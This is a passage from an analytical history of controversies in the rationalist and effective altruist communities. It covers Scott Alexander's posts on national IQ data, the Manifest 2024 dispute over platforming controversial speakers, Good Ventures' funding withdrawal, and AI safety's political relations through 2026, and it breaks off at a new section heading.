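On racism, Alexander argued that opponents of hereditarianism should welcome the low IQ estimates. Black Americans average about 85, and he reasoned that if genes fully explained the scores, Africans should also average about 85, because their genes are broadly similar. If the environment matters, Malawians should score much lower, since parasitic worms infect 30% of them and only 40% of pupils finish eighth grade. An average of 60 fits the environmental explanation. He added that if Malawi's true average were in the 80s, the environmental argument would fail.

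The first half of this is reasonable, provided the tests measure the same thing in both countries. A gap of 25 points between people of similar descent would then be strong evidence that poverty lowers scores. But it would not explain the gap between black and white Americans, and Alexander acknowledged that genes might still play a part. The second half doesn't follow. Malawians and black Americans could both score in the 80s for different environmental reasons, and leaving out malnourished pupils would also raise an average like Wicherts's.

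Alexander addressed the charge of absurdity with an explanation borrowed from the hereditarian blogger Emil Kirkegaard. People in rich countries usually picture someone with an IQ of 60 as having a condition such as Down's syndrome, which also affects speech and hearing. In this account, someone with the same score but no such condition would seem fairly normal and could do manual labour, basic retail or, Alexander joked, "writing for the New York Times".

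In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, Alexander quotes readers who found problems with this. One had worked with intellectually disabled people and attributed about 90% of their difficulty in communicating to cognition. Another had spent 18 months in a country with a supposed average IQ of about 70, where the neighbours seemed no less intelligent than people in America but most had never been to school. This reader had once helped an older woman make sense of a black-and-white photograph by pointing out the arm and where it joined the body. A person who has rarely seen a picture is at a disadvantage on a test made of diagrams.

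Lyman Stone, who writes about population, objected that African subsistence farmers make precise decisions about seed and fertilizer that someone with a real IQ of 60 could not make. He also raised the implications of an average of 60 for people below it. With the usual standard deviation of 15, about 16% of Malawians would score under 45 and about 2% under 30. Alexander said this point gave him "the most pause", but answered that IQ stops being a good guide to practical skills somewhere in that range.

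He then estimated why Malawians seem so much more capable than Lynn's number implies. His percentages, which are guesses, attribute 5% of the gap to bad data, 5% to obvious cultural bias in the tests, 40% to IQ breaking down as a concept among people with very little education, and 50% to wrong ideas about what a low IQ looks like. The third explanation weakens his argument about racism. If the tests measure something different in Malawi, the 25 points cannot show how far poverty has lowered intelligence there, and may mostly reflect how badly people with little schooling do on tests that resemble school.

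Alexander gave the bad-data explanation only 5% because other sources show a similar pattern. He cited the World Bank's figures on learning and a newer preprint, by people he described as affiliated with Lynn and scientific racism, which estimated Malawi's average IQ at 66. The World Bank's figures and Hassall's result with PISA confirm that pupils in very poor countries do badly on school tests, but not that 60 or 66 is the right number for a whole population. The preprint is weaker evidence because it used national income and social development to help estimate IQ, so its estimates had to follow wealth to some extent. Stone had also found that although IQ goes with national income at any one time, changes in IQ do not predict changes in income, and Alexander said he wanted to learn more about that.

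Alexander accepted several corrections. He had read the geneticist David Reich as saying that Europeans before farming were two or three standard deviations below modern people in genetic IQ, which would have put them between 55 and 70. Stone explained that Reich meant standard deviations of a polygenic score, each worth only three or four IQ points, so the figure was about 90. The post had also mentioned Lynn's "personal racist opinions/activities". A reader, Bob Jacobs, thought this far too mild for the editor of Mankind Quarterly, a journal whose founders included Josef Mengele's mentor, a Nazi geneticist. Alexander replied, "No contesting any of this."

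In the two posts, written eleven years after the private email, he publicly endorsed the general pattern of Lynn's results, including very low scores in Africa, and attributed much of it to poverty. He took no position on whether genes explain part of the American gap. He ended the first post by calling the data a reason for optimism about charity, and in the second he recommended a group that adds iodine to salt.

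Alexander conceded that the post might have caused less trouble if he had asked only why school test scores were so low in Africa, but thought that then "nobody would have cared". One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought the attention was a mistake for someone so worried about AI. The reader wrote that if people came to see fear of AI as a right-wing cause, it would become much harder to agree on limits, and anyone on the left who shared the fear would first have to disavow Alexander.

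## The Manifest conference and the argument over whom to host, 2024–2026

A conference has to choose which names to put on its website, whereas anyone could comment on LessWrong or in the culture war thread without an invitation. In June 2024, the choices at Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, started a long argument about platforming, which means giving someone a place to speak or a billing.

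About 600 people attended Manifest 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. The prediction-market company Manifold Markets organized it with Manifund, a grantmaking nonprofit. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, ran the event with two colleagues and invited about two thirds of the guests himself. In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), his reply to critics, he listed the 57 speakers featured on the website. They included the election forecaster Nate Silver, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and several AI safety researchers. One session was about Aristotle's *Metaphysics*.

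Chen also explained seven invitations that had drawn objections. The invitees were Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer; Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who defends genetic screening of embryos; Razib Khan, who writes about genetics; Stephen Hsu, a physicist; Brian Chau, who campaigns against slowing down AI; and Simone and Malcolm Collins, a couple who want people to have more children.

### The Guardian's report

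On 16 June the Guardian published *Sam Bankman-Fried Funded a Group with Racist Ties. FTX Wants its $5m Back*, by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. They reported that the bankruptcy estate of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Bankman-Fried ran until it collapsed in 2022, wanted back $5 million that had gone to Lightcone. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Wilson and Winston also linked several guests at Manifest to racism or eugenics.

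*In Defence of Manifest 2024* (Quillette, 2024), written by an attendee, attacks the report and lists its factual errors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had already pointed out most of them on Twitter.

| What Wilson and Winston wrote | The objection |
|---|---|
| Manifold runs Manifund, a prediction market | Manifund makes grants and is a separate organization |
| Lightcone used FTX money to buy Lighthaven | Habryka said that no FTX money went into the purchase |
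| Habryka is the registered agent of the company that owns the property | He is not |
| Lightcone is that company's sole member | The sole member is the Center for Applied Rationality |
| Habryka did not respond to a request for comment | Habryka said he never received an email |

The Guardian took nearly two days to correct the report. It could have avoided the first error by checking Manifund's homepage. The dispute over the purchase is different because it was part of a lawsuit in which the estate stood to gain by alleging a link and Lightcone by denying one. Where the money went also has no bearing on whom Manifest should have invited.

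None of the five errors was about the guests. Nobody disputed that Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s, that Anomaly had published a paper called "Defending Eugenics", or that Khan had written for a far-right magazine and sent a letter to VDare, a white-nationalist site. Quillette objected to how Wilson and Winston interpreted these facts. Hanania had apologized and now spends much of his time mocking the populist right. Anomaly uses "eugenics" for voluntary choices, such as screening embryos, while many readers associate the word with forced sterilization and the Nazis. A fair report would have included both points and could still have asked why Manifest invited these guests. Chen himself called it an "uncomfortable fact" that he had invited a handful of controversial speakers.

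### Eight special guests

The next day an attendee using the name Maniano published a more careful criticism on the EA Forum, *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024). Maniano had gone to three events in a row at Lighthaven: LessOnline, Lightcone's event for writers and readers of rationalist blogs; Summer Camp, a week of informal sessions; and Manifest. Maniano enjoyed most of it and thought the Guardian's report was flawed, but agreed with its central charge.

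Maniano classed eight of the special guests at LessOnline and Manifest under eugenics or human biodiversity (HBD). The eight did not include Alexander or Hsu, though Maniano considered both at least sympathetic to some HBD beliefs. Maniano did not list the eight, so nobody else can check them. The category also combines two separate subjects, since a parent can screen embryos for disease without having any opinion about race.

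One commenter divided the eight by about 60 speakers and got 13%. That is probably too high for Manifest alone, since the eight came from two events. Another commenter counted more than 70 invited speakers across all three events, which would make the share about 11% at most. Both figures are lower than the share of Slate Star Codex readers who leaned towards HBD in the 2020 survey, which was nearly 30%, but those readers answered anonymously, while the conference listed its special guests on its website.

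Maniano also described how some attendees sounded each other out. They would mention an interest in "demographics", ask what someone thought of Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, or use a slur and watch the reaction. People who stayed calm and were good company could end up at a party at Curtis Yarvin's house. Yarvin was not a guest at Manifest and did not attend, though his assistant did. According to Maniano, almost everyone from the three events who was "vaguely racist" went to the party, as did many who were merely curious.

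Some other attendees noticed much less. Nathan Young, a forecaster who had objected to Hanania's billing the year before, heard hardly any racist opinions. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, heard none, though she attended only her own session. But a volunteer called huw saw much of what Maniano had seen and would have stayed away if he had known beforehand. These accounts can all be true, because there were hundreds of sessions and people who test a stranger's reaction before sharing such opinions won't share them with everyone.

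Maniano made one serious mistake in the post. To show that a bad speaker can ruin a good idea, Maniano imagined a talk on healthier babies by someone with strong opinions about the Holocaust. Some readers concluded that Manifest had hosted a Holocaust denier. An attendee at the session that inspired the example said the speaker had only been explaining, in answer to a question, that the Nazis' reasons for killing Jews differed from their reasons for eugenic killings. Maniano said the speaker was neither a denier nor an antisemite and regretted using the example.

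### Billing and standing

The critics' most direct charge was that billing a speaker beside someone like Nate Silver makes that speaker look worth hearing, perhaps on every subject. Chen answered that he had invited people for other work. Hanania had run a forecasting competition with Manifold and written to American regulators in support of Kalshi, a prediction market. Chau came to debate Elmore about whether to pause AI development. Chen had enjoyed the Collinses' books and been impressed by a talk Anomaly gave on embryo screening. His co-founder Stephen Grugett had invited Hsu and Khan. Chen found some of Hanania's Twitter posts "quite distasteful" and would not have invited him for those alone.

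This is a good answer for Hanania and Chau, whose invitations had a clear connection to forecasting or AI. TracingWoodgrains, who was also a guest, added that Hanania regularly tells his right-wing readers where they have lost touch with reality. The answer is weaker for Anomaly, because embryo screening was both the reason for the invitation and part of what people objected to. It is also incomplete for all of them, because an audience can't limit a speaker's standing to prediction markets.

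Young proposed a compromise in which anyone could buy a ticket and talk about anything, but the organizers would reserve the title of special guest for people with good forecasting records or something interesting to say, people "who we want to grow up to be". He thought this would give provocative people much less reason to come. Jason, a commenter, also found it easier to justify denying someone special-guest billing than refusing them admission. This answers much of the complaint about censorship, because leaving a writer's name off the website hardly silences him if he can still buy a ticket and has a large audience of his own.

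Nobody measured whether a billing at Manifest changed what the audience thought of a speaker. The organizers could have asked attendees to rate the guests before and after the weekend. Maniano's observation that the controversial guests drew a crowd interested in eugenics is evidence of whom a billing attracts, which is a separate effect.

### Who stays away

A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank commented on Chen's post that Manifest would probably want them to attend, but they did not go because of the "edgy" guests. They would rather talk about forecasting than help "balance out" such people. The forecaster withdrew one example of those guests' beliefs because it misdescribed an essay by Hanania, but did not change their mind about going. Another commenter, who had ranked among the top 25 on the forecasting site Metaculus, said they would never attend a conference where a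 "scientific racist" gave a talk.

A black attendee gave the most detailed account. They nearly stayed home because of Hanania, and at the conference they overheard someone ask him why minorities, meaning black people, "perform so poorly in so many domains". They also had friendly conversations with some of the edgier guests, felt fine afterwards, and generally prefer a culture that allows such talk. But they pointed out that many reasonable people would not feel fine, and that Hanania blames civil rights law for "woke" institutions when the same law is the reason they have basic rights. Another commenter replied that averages are not individuals, and that she had never minded hearing about IQ differences between men and women. This missed the point. The attendee was explaining why people distrust someone who makes a career of such differences and then draws policy from them, and had not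 confused averages with individuals.

*Responses to Manifest are not about Manifest*, another EA Forum post, argues that the critics cared little about any one guest. According to the post, they feared that minorities would feel unwelcome in EA, that an identity important to them would become associated with racists, and ultimately that the racism behind segregation and the Holocaust could return.

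Ben Millwood, an EA Forum member, thought the word "controversial" was causing confusion. He argued that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and nuclear power are both controversial, but neither would make an attendee feel unwelcome. He called racism and transphobia "exclusionary" beliefs because they are about people who are, or might be, in the conversation. A commenter called River answered that every belief puts somebody off. River argued that an anti-nuclear campaigner might avoid a conference with a pro-nuclear speaker, and that there is no principled way to decide which beliefs count as exclusionary.

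Ben Stewart tested River's answer with a thought experiment in which Alice sincerely believes that everyone named Bob is a secret evil alien whom she ought to attack. River agreed that a conference could exclude her, but only because she might commit a crime. Jeff Kaufman thought the threat of violence was a distraction and suggested a version in which Alice believes that people named Bob do not matter morally, but will obey the law and treat Bob politely at the conference. Jason then asked whether she could argue for this belief and still be treating Bob with respect.

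Kaufman's version is the most useful because Alice has done nothing wrong under open-discussion norms. Bob still has a reason to stay away that the anti-nuclear campaigner lacks, since accepting Alice's conclusion would mean that Bob's interests don't count. But the example applies to fewer people than the critics wanted, because someone who thinks groups differ in average IQ may still believe that everybody matters equally.

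The defenders had a stronger case against guilt by association. Tor Barstad, another commenter, asked at what degree of separation it should stop. Maniano's post listed Yarvin's assistant and a researcher who had collaborated with the hereditarian blogger Emil Kirkegaard. On that basis, someone could also object to people who had lunch with them. A reasonable stopping point, though, is to judge guests by what they themselves have written or done. That rule would clear the assistant, unless he had published something objectionable himself, and still leave Hanania's record open to debate.

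How many people stay away is also an empirical question. Chen reported that attendees gave Manifest an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend, but this feedback came only from people who attended. He later said that two respondents had described behaviour he considered unacceptable. Chen believed that EA's left-leaning culture turned away talented people in even greater numbers, but when Jason asked for specific examples, he said that his impression was "super vibes-based". Habryka had heard from many conservatives who felt unwelcome at EA events. He also recalled that animal-rights activists had disrupted an EA conference in 2015 by blocking the food and screaming at people who ate meat, though that concerned conduct rather than belief.

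There are several first-hand accounts of people staying away from Manifest because of its guests, and weaker evidence that people avoid EA because of its politics. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, suggested a survey. Manifold could have asked its own traders why they had not bought a ticket.

### Discussion and advocacy

Another charge was that people who say they are only discussing race and IQ are often recruiting. David Mathers, an EA Forum member, wrote that the far right has strong incentives to hide how extreme it is and sometimes does so. Millwood had heard many people describe racists as looking for an intellectual home and settling, like parasites, in the few places that let them in. He thought this description was worth keeping in mind but hadn't seen enough concrete evidence to vouch for it.

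The accusation is hard to disprove, because a recruiter and a curious person may ask the same questions. One defender guessed that most prominent HBD writers just enjoy an intriguing idea and the thrill of a taboo. Another attendee, tailcalled, said that he had started HBD conversations at LessOnline without first sounding people out, and that he considered many HBD claims "junk". His example shows that the subject can attract critics as well as converts. Maniano's account of code words and late-night remarks is better evidence of concealment, since people with nothing to hide don't usually need a code. But people might also use one because they fear being denounced for an honest question.

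The best reply to this charge is that believers in HBD will hear few good objections if they are excluded and can speak only among themselves. Elmore's debate with Chau roughly fits this argument. She would never have debated him on a podcast, because she did not want to give his organization a wider audience, but she found that people at Manifest who sympathized with him were willing to listen to her.

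That debate had an opponent on the stage. Chen arranged an opponent for Chau, but he mentioned none when explaining the other invitations. A commenter on his post objected to giving such guests a platform "without some kind of informed counterweight". The objection is reasonable, because few prediction-market traders know enough genetics to rebut a hereditarian. A conversation in a courtyard may introduce more people to the hereditarian's error without exposing it. Nobody has followed attendees over time to learn whether such conversations weaken or strengthen hereditarian beliefs.

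### Selective openness

Critics also doubted that Manifest was as open as its organizers believed. Stewart pointed out that forecasting has much in common with actuarial science, safety engineering, statistics and the formal analysis of risk, yet few of the speakers came from those fields. Several had little connection to prediction markets but were strongly associated with controversy. He suspected that at least some of the organizers enjoyed provocation. He also distinguished letting everyone in from attracting a wide range of people, which a conference can fail to do without turning anyone away.

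Chen denied that he enjoyed controversy. A couple of months before the conference, he and his colleagues had worried that they had invited too many controversial people and that this would keep others away, the same selection process that had changed The Motte. He tried to correct this by inviting guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". Another organizer, who sympathized with much of Maniano's post, said that she could probably defend each disputed invitation individually, including some to people whose style she disliked. Both remarks help explain how the guest list came to include so many people known for offending others. The organizers had a reason for each invitation, and nobody had to decide on the overall mix.

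The charge of selective tolerance fits Habryka less well. He considers Wayne Hsiung, the head of the animal-rights group whose members disrupted the 2015 conference, "a pretty terrible person", but thought Manifest should invite him if he promised not to stage a protest. Manifest did exclude people for their conduct. It had security guards, two people who took attendees' complaints, and a short list of people it would not admit. Saul Munn, one of the organizers, described having to decide under stress, after an hour or two of research, whether to admit a man whom Summer Camp had turned away. He said yes and was unsure afterwards whether that was right, but the man never came.

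Defenders also argued more generally for tolerance, saying that a forum which punishes people for their conclusions stops finding truths. Habryka argued that anyone who follows arguments honestly over a long enough career will reach some conclusions that other people shun. There is evidence for this in the history of the rationalists and effective altruists, who took the dangers of AI seriously when few others did. In the discussion of Good Ventures' later announcement, a commenter described projects to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter as among the best ways to help animals, and argued that they could get funding only because effective altruists had once been willing to explore strange ideas.

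These successes do not show that the same tolerance has produced truths about race. The rationalists were early on AI, but the hereditarians among them have yet to establish their main claim. Millwood's distinction also weakens the argument, because a conference could welcome nearly every unpopular idea in science and philosophy and still decline to feature a few people who write about the inferiority of others. Defenders rightly warn that the list of exceptions could grow, but Manifest already kept a list of people it would not admit, and that list had stayed short.

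### Lightcone as landlord and host

Much of the criticism fell on Lightcone, which rented Manifest its venue but did not choose its guests. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* says that Lightcone would rent to a wide variety of people to cover its costs, at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects it considered good for the world. Habryka described Manifest as a paying client. Its organizers had told him repeatedly that any limit on whom they admitted would be very costly to them.

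Lightcone's discounts weakened any claim that it was a neutral landlord, because they meant it was already judging which events were worth supporting. It also ran LessOnline, so it was a host as well as a landlord for some of the guests in question, and it advertised the three events together. When a commenter pointed out that outsiders could easily take Manifest for a rationalist project, Habryka conceded that this was fair.

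Habryka was less permissive than Chen, and the two had argued over the previous year or two about whether certain people should be more clearly excluded. He still considered himself far more tolerant than most people. He admired Manifest's openness overall, and thought a more conventional forecasting conference would also be a good idea and would gladly host one. He said he had found many LessWrong users despicable, but that his job was to let others form their own opinions of them.

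### Good Ventures withdraws

Lightcone depended on donors, and Good Ventures, the most important donor to effective altruism, had begun to pull back. The foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, it gave mainly on the advice of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. On 14 June 2024, just after Manifest and two days before the Guardian's report, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of its grants in any one area. It said that working on so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin.

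Writing for Open Philanthropy in *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologized to the groups that would lose money. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures published a list of what it was dropping, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Commenters compiled one that included the welfare of wild animals, shrimp and insects, and research into whether digital minds could matter morally. The research group Rethink Priorities confirmed that the cuts affected its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. None of these subjects concerns race, so anger about Hanania cannot explain the whole decision. The Guardian's report could not have caused the announcement, which came earlier.

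The cuts also affected the rationalists. Open Philanthropy had already ended its support for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. In the discussion of the announcement, Habryka complained that Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but could no longer receive grants for it. He thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" rather than narrowing its priorities. Moskovitz did not deny that he had excluded people broadly. He said he could not get to know every grantee, had disagreed with the results too often to trust by default, and would rather lose some good opportunities than go on as before.

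### Reputation or responsibility

Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about why. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz was avoiding grants that would hurt his public reputation or were "weird" in ways that might harm him. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, adding that such grants hurt the whole movement as well as him. He later regretted agreeing, because readers then attributed everything to public relations. He said that attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also limited, and ran out sooner than money did.

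Moskovitz's most personal explanation was that he no longer wanted to see someone he loathed get a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He did not name the person or the event, and according to Chen no EA funder had sponsored Manifest. But Moskovitz blamed decoupling, the rationalist habit of setting aside a speaker's other opinions, for making room for such people even in spaces that others ran. He thought this had become a purity test that welcomed "the most fringe of opinion holders" as long as they had one belief that was both true and contrarian. He cited a recent EA Forum post as a stark example, and another reader guessed that he meant one of the posts about Manifest.

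Habryka answered that rationalists are selective about whom they respect. He said that refusing to dismiss someone's work on one subject because of their opinions on another did not amount to welcoming them into the community. He thought Good Ventures would lose more than it gained, because the strange projects it was dropping had attracted both the thoughtful people whom AI safety needed and other donors, such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found that hard to believe. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as it grew, and thought the two problems were related.

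In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast from May 2025, Habryka said the change happened between mid-2023 and early 2024. He claimed that because of Moskovitz's concern for his reputation, Open Philanthropy could fund only obviously safe projects, as its staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. Habryka is not a neutral witness, since he had lost funding and had said that Open Philanthropy's grants did more harm than good. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but supplied a written response.

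A commenter on the podcast, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Habryka had mistaken a moral disagreement for a worry about appearances. As the commenter read it, Moskovitz considered some of the rationalists' views and actions racist and did not want to be responsible for supporting them. The commenter suggested that critics talk about reputation partly to avoid an endless argument about the meaning of racism.

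Moskovitz's own comments support parts of both accounts. He cared about reputation, and gave the example of a 2019 Good Ventures grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People there still blamed Moskovitz, who had not even voted for Boudin. For the same reason, he doubted that giving the money to an independent grantmaker would protect him. But he also objected to having paid for a platform that nobody had traced to him, which he would have had less reason to do if he worried only about appearances. He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it seemed likely to do good on balance. That goes beyond public relations, though he never said in these comments that racism was the reason.

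Habryka said the decision was discouraging people from working on unpopular questions. Moskovitz acknowledged that it had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. In an update on 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider grants for research on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and in research on the long-term future. The update did not mention Lightcone.

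### After 2024

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, published in November 2024, Habryka asked readers for $3 million to fund Lightcone for the next year. It had about $200,000 left in the bank. Lightcone had bought the Lighthaven property for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. He wrote that Lightcone's past funders could "largely no longer fund us", for reasons mostly unrelated to its cost-effectiveness. Private donors gave enough to keep Lightcone open, and at the end of 2025 it was raising money again.

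Chen had not decided in June 2024 whether to hold another Manifest, but it returned to Lighthaven in 2025, as did LessOnline. He had promised no bans and stood by every speaker he had invited, though he thought he could have done more to find kind and gracious guests. After one attendee reported that the event had upset his girlfriend, Chen said he wanted to find a way for people like her to enjoy it. Munn told Maniano that he would be glad to see them again. Habryka expected fewer complaints in future, since people could now judge from past conferences whether they wanted to come. That would also make it easier for people who had been put off to stay away. Nobody seems to have repeated Maniano's count for the guest lists of 2025 or 2026.

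## AI safety's reputation and alliances, to December 2026

Lightcone lost funding when Good Ventures withdrew, and Moskovitz's comments suggest that the rationalists' reputation contributed to the decision. The effect of the forum discussions on AI safety's relations with other groups is harder to determine. The researchers, investors and politicians who rejected AI safety usually had several reasons, some of which would have applied even without this history.

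### The TESCREAL argument

The most developed attempt to connect the pursuit of advanced AI with racism came from AI ethics, whose researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. In April 2024 the journal First Monday published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who once held many of the beliefs the paper attacks. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalled reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil, deciding that nobody could stop superintelligent machines from arriving, and later working as Kurzweil's research assistant.

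The acronym TESCREAL covers seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the libertarian strand of transhumanism, and Bostrom sent his 1996 email to its mailing list. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world suddenly, cosmists want to spread minds through the universe, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

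Gebru and Torres start with the eugenics of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, whose supporters wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist and president of the British Eugenics Society, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists wanted individuals to choose their own improvements, through genetic engineering and computers rather than state breeding programmes. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, and trace people, money and ideas from it to the organizations now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. They argue that the old habit of ranking people by intelligence survived, and cite Bostrom's email as part of the evidence. They also argue that AI companies now build systems that harm marginalized people while talking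 about "safety" and the good of humanity.

The paper also makes an argument that a reader could accept while rejecting its whole genealogy. Engineers test a product against its intended task, but AGI has no particular task, so nobody can say which tests would show it to be safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with defined uses instead. Many people who fear AGI hold a similar view.

The genealogy matters only if the eugenicists' attitudes survived and still affect what people build. A common ancestor does not show that they did, since Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. The surveys of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex show that a sizeable minority of readers were sympathetic to hereditarianism, but these were surveys of blog readers, not of the staff of AI companies.

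The link from those attitudes to harmful products is weaker still. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These were narrow programs with a defined use, the kind that Gebru and Torres recommend. Their makers could neglect darker-skinned women in their data and tests without hoping for a posthuman future.

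### Replies, and why the two camps stayed apart

Critics of the acronym have mostly objected to its grouping of different philosophies. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing in 2023 about an earlier version of the idea, compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it joined philosophies with incompatible principles and ignored a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, was defending his own movement. In 2024 Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and added that Torres had taken philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

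The TESCREAL label is a poor guide to AI policy because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and people who are building it as fast as they can. Gebru and Torres can answer that a bundle doesn't have to be uniform, and that its members did share mailing lists, conferences and donors. Torres has argued that these people all want the same posthuman future and disagree only about how to reach it, but a government deciding whether to halt a training run needs to know about that disagreement.

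In the November newsletter, Torres counted a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a sign that the idea was spreading. Amodei had read a book by Kurzweil in 2007 and was excited enough to discuss it with a visiting friend. But Torres read the same book and came to oppose AGI, so reading it doesn't determine what someone will conclude.

The order of events suggests that Bostrom's email was not what first separated the two camps. Gebru attacked effective altruism's influence on AI research in Wired in November 2022, two months before he published it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru and three people who had co-written the paper that led to her exit from Google replied that the letter ignored harms already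 under way, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also objected to the institute's longtermism. Both camps wanted governments to restrain the same companies that spring, but they did not join forces.

Disagreement over priorities can explain most of that quarrel. Ethics researchers feared that talk of extinction would draw attention and money away from people AI was already hurting. The fear about attention may be mistaken. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. The fear about money may still be right, because a grant spent on existential risk can't also be spent on immediate harms.

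Gebru and Torres wrote a long paper about the history of race science, so that history clearly deepened the distrust, but it probably did not create the split. Even if every rationalist had rejected hereditarianism from the start, Gebru would still have thought that AGI was an untestable goal and that worrying about extinction was a distraction.

### Thiel's two investments

Critics who connect AI safety to the far right often begin with Peter Thiel's money. He was an early and important donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and his venture fund also invested in Tlon, Yarvin's software company. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, recounts that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, whose company, DeepMind, Thiel also helped fund. Gyges also reproduces a 2023 post in which Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky, who had wanted to make AI safe,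 with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly through that introduction.

Thiel later turned against Yudkowsky. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, which newspapers reported from leaked recordings, Thiel said a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay by the software engineer Ian Duncan, lists Yudkowsky among those Thiel placed in the Antichrist's "legion".

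Thiel uses religious language to make a fairly ordinary political argument. He fears that people who are frightened enough of technology will accept a world government strong enough to suppress it, and he thinks such a government would be worse than the technology. Some of Yudkowsky's writing gives him support for this argument. In a 2023 Time essay, which Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large AI training runs. But countries have banned chemical weapons by treaty without creating a world government, so a limit on AI would not have to end in the tyranny Thiel describes.

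### Andreessen, Yarvin and the White House

Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm had also invested in Tlon, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land and named him among the movement's "patron saints". He also listed ideas he considered enemies of progress, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He thus grouped AI safety with AI ethics, whereas a few months later Gebru and Torres grouped it with the people building AGI.

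Andreessen took from Land the belief that markets and machines drive each other forward and that people should welcome this. The manifesto is not evidence that Andreessen shared Land's views on race or democracy, but it does show how far Land's ideas about AI were from Yudkowsky's. Land welcomed the prospect of machine intelligence escaping human control, which Yudkowsky had founded an institute to prevent.

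Yarvin found readers close to power. In a 2021 podcast, J. D. Vance, then running for the Senate with $15 million of support from Thiel, mentioned Yarvin by name while advising Donald Trump to fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with his own people. Vance became vice president in January 2025. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes that Yarvin "watched his ideas come to fruition in the vice president's office", but the record does not support so strong a claim. Although Yarvin had proposed retiring all government employees, other conservatives had wanted such a purge for decades, and Trump signed an order making many officials easier to fire in October 2020, before Vance's remark. The administration has also not carried out Yarvin's proposal to divide America into sovereign joint-stock companies.

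Vance, Yarvin and Thiel did not help the rationalists on AI. Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that worrying about it would not win the future. Yarvin told Razib Khan, one of the disputed guests at Manifest, that he did not believe AI threatened humanity's existence. Huxiu's summary of Duncan describes rationalism and anti-democratic politics as merging on their way into government, then reports in the same paragraph that Thiel turned against AI safety advocates. The report about Thiel fits the policy dispute better than the claim of a merger.

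Rationalists, Thiel and Land all believed early on that AI would become extremely powerful. That belief brought them together on the same blogs and at the same gatherings when most people found the subject silly, but people who held it could still disagree about who should be allowed to stop AI. Once AI systems began to work, that disagreement became the main issue, and having shared a donor in 2008 mattered little by comparison.

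By September 2026 the administration was openly attacking AI safety. The Department of War (the Pentagon) posted online that it stood for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, describes the post as the start of a "blood feud" between effective altruism and the White House. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, reports that an internal White House memo accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". This accusation, that they care too much about distant creatures, is nearly the opposite of the complaint that they tolerate people who rank human beings.

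### Jacob Coxon resigns

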